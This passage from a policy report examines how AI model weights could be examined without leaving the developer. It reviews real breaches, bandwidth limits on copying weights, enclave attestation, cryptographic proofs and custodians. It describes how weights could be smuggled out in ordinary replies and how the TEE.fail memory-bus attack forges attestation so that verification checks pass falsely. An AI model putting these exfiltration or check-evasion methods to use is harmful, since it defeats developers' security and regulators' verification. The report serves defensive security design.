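The European Commission's security record matters most to AI developers because the AI Office is part of the Commission. On 30 January 2026, the Commission found traces of hackers in the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. This first attack of the year was small. The hackers may have seen some names and phone numbers, and the Commission cleaned the system within nine hours.

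Attackers breached the Commission through software from the company Ivanti. A similar breach affected the Netherlands' Council for the Judiciary and the Dutch data protection authority, from which attackers obtained staff contact details (Infosecurity Magazine's *European Governments Breached in Zero-Day Attacks Targeting Ivanti*). The data protection authority also coordinates the country's supervision of algorithms. Dividing secrets among several authorities would give a developer little protection if they all used the same faulty product.

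The second attack, in March, began with a security tool. The Commission used Trivy, a program that scans other software for known weaknesses, and installed a version that criminals had tampered with. It arrived through the normal update channel. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reconstructed what followed:

- On 19 March the attackers obtained a digital key to the Commission's account with Amazon's cloud service. The key came with management rights over other Commission accounts.
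- The same day they searched for more passwords and keys. They also attached a new key to an existing user, so that their activity would be harder to spot.
- On 24 March the Commission's security centre received alerts about misuse of the account and unusually heavy network traffic. It secured the stolen key the next day.
- On 28 March an extortion group published about 340 gigabytes of data, or 92 gigabytes compressed.

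The account served the Commission's public websites, and the Commission said its internal systems were unaffected. CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into other accounts. But a regulator that rented a cloud cluster to run an AI model would depend on the same kind of keys. Copying the two-terabyte example model within the five days before the alerts would have required a steady 37 megabits per second, which many home internet connections can sustain.

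The Commission noticed the third attack on 22 October and confirmed it four weeks later, after Politico reported it. The attack was still under investigation in late November. According to Martin (2026), *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, Politico reported that the attackers used ARTEX, a free program that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit weaknesses. The FBI says some ARTEX users have gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

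The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days. The attackers also took names and email addresses from EU Academy, a training website, and on 23 November a spokesman would not say whether the campaign was under control (ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026)).

Nobody has reported a theft from the AI Office in any of these attacks. But the office had sent developers its first formal questions, including some about cybersecurity, two months before the October attack, and it may already have held some of the answers. The EU's institutions also have no common way to exchange sensitive documents, which makes it hard to move such material safely (The Next Web's *EU officials were targeted on WhatsApp, an internal document shows*).

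### Law firms and the companies they rely on

Williams & Connolly, a Washington firm known for defending politicians and large companies, told clients in October 2025 that hackers had used a previously unknown software flaw to enter a few of its lawyers' email accounts. The New York Times reported that investigators suspected Chinese state hackers, who had also targeted other American law firms. Williams & Connolly said it had no evidence that the hackers took files from its client databases. Another Washington firm, Wiley Rein, had reported a similar intrusion into its email that July.

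Google's security researchers described a wider campaign in September 2025, in which hackers linked to China had been planting a program called Brickstorm at American law firms and technology companies, often on network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. The hackers went unnoticed for 393 days on average. At law firms they seemed to want information about national security and trade, and at technology companies they also looked for source code.

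Some thefts from law firms have come through suppliers. In early 2021 criminals exploited a file-transfer product made by Accellion and published documents belonging to the American firm Jones Day.

These cases mostly involve email and ordinary client documents. None of the published accounts describes the theft of source code or other technical evidence that a firm held under a protective order. That may be because the hackers wanted other things, or because the strictest orders keep code off law firms' networks.

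A model's size would not necessarily stop a thief. In 2023 criminals published more than a terabyte of documents from HWL Ebsworth, an Australian law firm that worked for dozens of government agencies, and claimed to have taken more. The published documents alone were over half the size of the example model.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Limiting outgoing data to 1 megabit per second would make stealing the example model take about 185 days. The limit works only if somebody notices the thief within that time, and several of these intruders went unnoticed for longer.

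| Target | Way in | Suspects | Time with access | Share of the example model that a thief could copy in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US courts, disclosed 2025 | Stolen logins; outdated server | Russian state hackers | Years | All |
| OCC, disclosed 2025 | Administrator's account | None named officially | About 20 months | All |
| Brickstorm victims, 2025 | Often network equipment | Hackers linked to China | 393 days on average | All |
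| EMA, 2020 (second intrusion) | Flaws in two-step login | Russian hackers | More than a month | At least 16% |
| European Commission's cloud account, March 2026 | Tampered security tool | Criminals | Five days before the first alerts | 3% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the victims, because months of continuous copying from a single store of weights should be easier to notice than a few stolen emails, which blend into normal traffic. Heavy traffic was one of the signs that alerted the Commission in March. But a limit on copying speed only delays a theft, and an organisation that takes more than a year to find an intruder may not notice before the copying is complete.

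Keeping the material offline is a stronger defence. The known ways into these organisations, such as stolen passwords, phishing and flaws in connected software, all depend on a network. None of the attackers is known to have reached a computer with no network connection, like the one that holds OpenAI's code in the New York authors' case. Someone could still bring tampered software to that computer on a drive, but the software could not send the code out.

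Offline storage doesn't protect the notes, reports and emails that examiners write afterwards. These usually end up on ordinary office systems, where most of these attackers found what they wanted.

### Are developers any safer?

AI developers have also failed to protect their secrets. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology, but did not reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public didn't learn of the breach until the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

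Like the Nevada technician Ronald Harris, Google engineer Linwei Ding misused access he already had. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account. He continued for about a year, and Google did not find out until December 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets.

In November 2023 Russian intelligence hackers broke into Microsoft, which runs many of OpenAI's models in its data centres. They guessed the password to an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication, the same lapse for which Wyden criticised the courts. They read senior executives' email for about seven weeks before Microsoft noticed, and later used what they found to reach some of its source code.

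None of these three thefts is known to have included a frontier model's weights. The earlier leaks of Meta's and Mistral's weights are more like compelled access than these thefts are, because both companies had shared the weights with approved outsiders.

This record does not show whether a developer is safer than a court or regulator. Developers have had more valuable models to steal, and a private company can often choose not to disclose a breach that a public body must report. The number of known incidents therefore depends as much on disclosure as on security. It also does not reflect one advantage developers have, which is that they can build their defences around the weights, while a court's computers have to serve every lawyer who files a case.

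A second copy of the weights would add risk even if the recipient were as secure as the developer. If each had an independent 10% chance of leaking the weights over some period, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%, almost twice the risk with a single copy.

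## Can a model be examined without its weights leaving the developer?

Almost every known test can be run without the weights leaving the developer. The examiner can send programs and questions to a machine that holds the weights and take away only the results. In 2026 two outside organisations tested one of Google's closed models without seeing its weights, and Google did not see their questions. The harder problem is whether the examiner can trust the developer, which might read the tests, run a different model or change the results. Secure enclaves, cryptographic proofs and neutral custodians reduce the need for that trust, but they cost more or have been tested less than ordinary examination on the developer's servers.

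### Sending the tests to the model

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the examiner's program on the real model, remotely or in a secured room at its office, and gives the examiner the results.

Other industries already use most of the safeguards needed to examine a model while its weights stay with the developer. Charnock and colleagues list accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the task requires, and records of who connected and what they did. For in-person visits, they add escorts, staff screening and document review rooms.

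An early trial involved data rather than a language model. In 2023 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for examining data without copying it, worked with the French video platform Dailymotion. Outside researchers used records of which videos Dailymotion had shown people to study how its algorithms affected society, but never saw the records themselves. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) calls the pilot a proof of concept. METR and the government testing institutes also test closed models on developers' systems, though mostly by sending prompts.

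This arrangement is cheap and keeps the weights where they are, but the examiner has to take the developer's word for almost everything else.

### Fifty-five years to copy a model

An examiner's results are usually tiny compared with the model, so the developer can make the exit very narrow. Suppose a hardware device lets only 100 megabytes a day leave the machine that holds the two-terabyte example model. Copying the weights would take:

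2 trillion bytes ÷ 100 million bytes a day = 20,000 days, or about 55 years.

At most 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of the file, could leave over the 20 working days of an examination. Even if a thief could compress the weights to a sixteenth of their size and still have a useful model, copying them would take about three and a half years. At a hundredth of their size, it would take 200 days, still far longer than most examinations.

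An examination room has no customers, so it can limit outgoing data more tightly than a commercial service, which has to send its customers their answers, as *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* points out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a one-terabyte model on a service whose daily traffic is about as large as the model. An attacker who controlled the servers could hide the weights in ordinary replies and get them all out in about a day.

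Anthropic has limited outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights since May 2025. It called those controls preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to copy the weights out before someone noticed. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit at Security Level 5 (SL5), so that it works even if nobody notices the attempt.

The limit protects possession of the weights much better than it protects anything else:

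- Answers for training an imitation: the 400 megabytes in the earlier example could leave in four days.
- A small part of the weights: the final layer of a model like LLaMA 65B takes up about 524 megabytes, or less than six days' allowance.
- Methods: an examiner can remember these, and no limit on network traffic affects memory.

The examiner loses some freedom too. Only about 6,000 readings of a model's activations could leave the developer's machine per day, so the examiner would have to do most of the analysis there.

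### How an enclave proves what it is running

A secure enclave encrypts a program and its data in the computer's memory, so that the machine's operator can't read them. That is little comfort to an examiner who doesn't know which program is inside. Attestation, the procedure for finding out, works roughly as follows in the account by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*:

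1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise its signature.
2. As the enclave starts, it calculates a fingerprint of each layer of its software, from the operating system to the testing program. It also creates a new key pair for private messages.
3. The examiner sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the fingerprints and the public half of the new key. The number shows that the report isn't an old one.
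4. The examiner checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the expected software. If the source code is public, anyone can rebuild the software and calculate the same fingerprints.
5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can open them, and the examiner does the same with the test questions.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should get it, and shuts down. The memory key disappears with it.

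Whoever launches the enclave gets one extra power, which is to switch it off.

The developer and the examiner may also want to keep their own code secret. The developer could then worry that the examiner's program will secretly send out the weights, and the examiner could worry that the developer's program will do the same with the questions. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list of harmless ones. Such a list includes adding two grids of numbers but not opening a network connection.

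### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The first trial between two organisations used no secret models or data. In 2024 OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic ran a test inside an Nvidia H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing. Both sides approved all the code, and the outside researcher could see the model's architecture. The trial showed that the procedure worked, but it did not show that a company would trust it with a valuable model.

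Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge University built a system that also leaves a public record (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). They had an enclave test the open model Llama 3.1 8B and sign a statement linking fingerprints of the model and the test to the result. Their design publishes the statement in a log without revealing the weights or the test questions, so a customer, or a court after an accident, could later check whether the model in use was the one that passed.

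The prototype was slow because its Amazon enclaves could not use AI chips. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 for the same model on an ordinary AI chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the chip. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with AI chips to be much cheaper, and Nvidia reports that running in an enclave slows its H100 chip by less than 5%.

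*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that outside organisations had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, used unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in the Singaporean context.

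This is the best evidence so far that a developer and an outside examiner can both keep their secrets, but three details weaken it. According to *Double Blind Evals*, some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary and would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI accepted code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the exact operating system. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, although an examiner who suspected Google of cheating would have wanted someone else to do so.

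The model was also small enough to run on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The two-terabyte example model needs at least 25 such chips, and Trask and colleagues describe secure clusters of these chips as the next milestone. Their pilot tested only outputs, although the same method could in principle test activations. In the United States, NIST, the federal standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

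### TEE.fail and the person in the server room

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on enclaves, which engineers also call trusted execution environments (TEEs). The attacker attaches a device between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

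The attack works because a program that writes the same value to the same place twice produces the same encrypted version both times. An attacker who knows some of the values can build a dictionary and use it to decrypt others. The researchers recovered secret signing keys from fully updated Intel machines. An attacker with such a key can forge the attestation report, so the examiner's checks pass even though the AI model is running with no protection. The forgery also works against Nvidia's AI chips, because their protection relies on the processor's.

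AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix because its product was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) and on two attacks against older memory earlier that year.

The risk from this attack depends on whose data centre houses the enclave. If it is the developer's, the person best placed to attach the device works for the developer. The developer already has the weights, but the attack would expose the examiner's questions or let the developer fake the result. If the enclave is in someone else's data centre, the weights are at risk as well. An enclave therefore protects an examiner much better from a developer's curious staff than from a developer determined to cheat.

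Attackers may not need physical access to an enclave if the software around it is faulty. Meta uses enclaves to run AI features on WhatsApp messages without reading the messages. The security company Trail of Bits audited that system and found 28 problems, eight of which could have let attackers get around the privacy protections (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

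### Proof without a trusted chip

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model gave a particular answer, without relying on any chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then calculates a proof that those weights produce that answer to the question asked. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", the examiner learns nothing else about the weights from it.

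Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. An old trick for checking multiplication is to add up the digits of each number until one digit is left. For 124 × 457 = 56,668, 124 and 457 both reduce to 7. Multiplying 7 by 7 gives 49, which reduces to 4, and 56,668 also reduces to 4, so the answer passes. A wrong answer passes this check about one time in nine. Cryptographic proofs use random checks that a false answer has almost no chance of passing.

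Cost used to rule them out for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. Newer systems are far faster. *Sable* (2026) compares several by how long they take per weight and per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second):

| System | Time per weight and token | Does it hide the weights? | Time to prove 1 million tokens from the example model |
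|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 30.2 picoseconds | Yes | Almost a year |
| Sable | 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds | No | 6 to 9 days |
| FlashProve | 0.56 picoseconds | Yes | 6 to 7 days |

The last column assumes that the example model uses all its weights for every token and that computing time is proportional to model size. Part of the improvement comes from faster chips. A week of computing for a million tokens is slow but feasible for a regulator's most important tests, so older claims that such proofs are hopelessly impractical no longer hold.

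*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that uses spot checks. Its proofs take milliseconds to make, compared with more than six minutes for zkLLM on the same 7-billion-weight model. But each proof must include some of the weights, so the method is unsuitable when the weights must stay secret.

Even a perfect proof doesn't show that the model is safe. It also doesn't show that the developer sells the same model to the public, unless the developer supplies proofs for some customers' answers too. Because the developer computes the proof, it ordinarily sees the examiner's question. Proofs are therefore more useful for settling whether a developer swapped the model than for finding hidden abilities.

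### A third party with the keys

One proposal is for a neutral custodian to hold a copy of the weights and run the examiner's tests on it. The developer could not watch the tests, change the model partway through or delete an old version that a court still needed, and the examiner would never have the file. The custodian would need secure premises and dozens of AI chips. No organisation is publicly known to do this for a frontier model. The closest tested system is the 2024 enclave software, which could run on a third party's cloud.

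Placing weights with a custodian creates another copy that could be stolen. A custodian that served five developers would also be a more attractive target than any one of them, because a single break-in could yield five models.

Encryption could reduce that danger. The developer could give the custodian an encrypted copy of the weights and split the key in two. If the key is a large number K, the developer picks a random number R, gives R to the custodian and keeps K − R. Neither number alone reveals anything about K, but an enclave that receives both can add them to recover the key and decrypt the weights for one examination. A thief who broke into the custodian between examinations would get a file they could not decrypt.

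Some cloud companies already run developers' models in their own data centres, as Microsoft does for OpenAI. Using one of them as custodian would not necessarily require copying the weights to another location, but the company would hardly be neutral, because it earns money from the developer's models.

### Who may watch the examiner?

The conflict over logging is the hardest to settle. The EU's rule on switching off logs helps stop a developer from adapting to the tests, but switching them off could also hide a theft of the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an arrangement has to protect the privacy of both the developer and the evaluator.

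| Settlement | What the developer sees | What could go wrong | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract not to log the tests | Nothing, if it keeps its promise | A broken promise; an unnoticed thief | In use |
| Shared log of approved programs | Which code ran, but not the secret data | The code itself may give away the test | Tried in 2024 with stand-ins |
| Signed log of fingerprints | Which versions of the model and test ran, and the result | It gives no warning of theft | Prototype, 2025 |
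| Count of data volume, without content | How much data left, when and through which account | Small thefts look like results | Proposal |
| Full log, sealed and held by a third party | Nothing until someone opens it | The third party may miss an attack in progress | Proposal |

The last two would work well together, and Anthropic already looks for unusual outgoing traffic as a sign of theft. If the amount of data that can leave is small enough, the developer can know, without reading the outgoing data, that nobody has taken a full copy of the weights.

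Traffic counts can reveal a little about the tests. A burst of traffic after a particular visit might show which experiment had worked. The machine could hide this by sending one package of the same size every evening and filling any unused space with random data.

The sealed log would be kept for later investigations. The machine would encrypt each entry so that only the third party could read it, and each entry would include a fingerprint of the one before. Every hour the developer would receive the latest fingerprint. If anyone later changed or deleted an entry, the fingerprints would no longer match. The third party would open the log only if the byte count looked wrong, the model appeared elsewhere or a judge ordered it. The log would be another target for hackers, but it would contain test questions and results rather than weights.

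None of this detects an examiner who collects the model's answers to train an imitation of it, because those answers look like ordinary test results. The practical defence is to limit requests to the number the agreed tests need.

### One examination and one inspection

If the AI Office suspected that a model was hiding an ability to carry out cyberattacks, or novelists suspected that a model had memorised 100 of their novels, they could get answers without a copy of the weights. No regulator or court is publicly known to have used either of these arrangements, but existing law could allow them.

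| | The AI Office's examination | The authors' inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The developer owns and houses it; the Commission's experts control the accounts on it | The developer owns and houses it; a neutral expert appointed by the judge operates it |
| Logs | The developer counts bytes; a third party holds the sealed full log | The developer counts bytes; the neutral expert holds the full log |
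| Exit | The developer's hardware lets out 100 megabytes a day, encrypted for the Commission | The neutral expert releases only files of numbers |
| Who can stop the work | The developer can cut the power, but must explain itself to the Commission at once | The neutral expert, subject to the judge |

In the AI Office's case, the developer would put a separate copy of the model on servers with no other connection and delete it afterwards. The experts would study its activations, retrain it, save their findings on those servers and send out only summaries. Once enclaves worked across enough chips at the same time, one would keep the developer's staff from reading the tests. Until then, the experts would have to rely on numbered seals on the server cabinets and a Commission official in the room, which would also make it harder to attach a device like the one in TEE.fail. If the limit of 100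 megabytes a day proved too low, the experts could ask for more, since EU law forbids limits that materially impede an evaluation.

The authors need much less. Their expert would write a program that runs each novel through the model and records the probability of every token. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, so at 4 bytes per probability the results for all 100 books would fill about 52 megabytes. The neutral expert would check that the program could output only these probabilities, run it and give the results to the authors' side. The developer would see the program and the results only if the authors used them as evidence, and could then ask the neutral expert to run the test again. The neutral expert would also keep a backup to prevent a loss like the one the newspapers had when their work was on OpenAI's machine.
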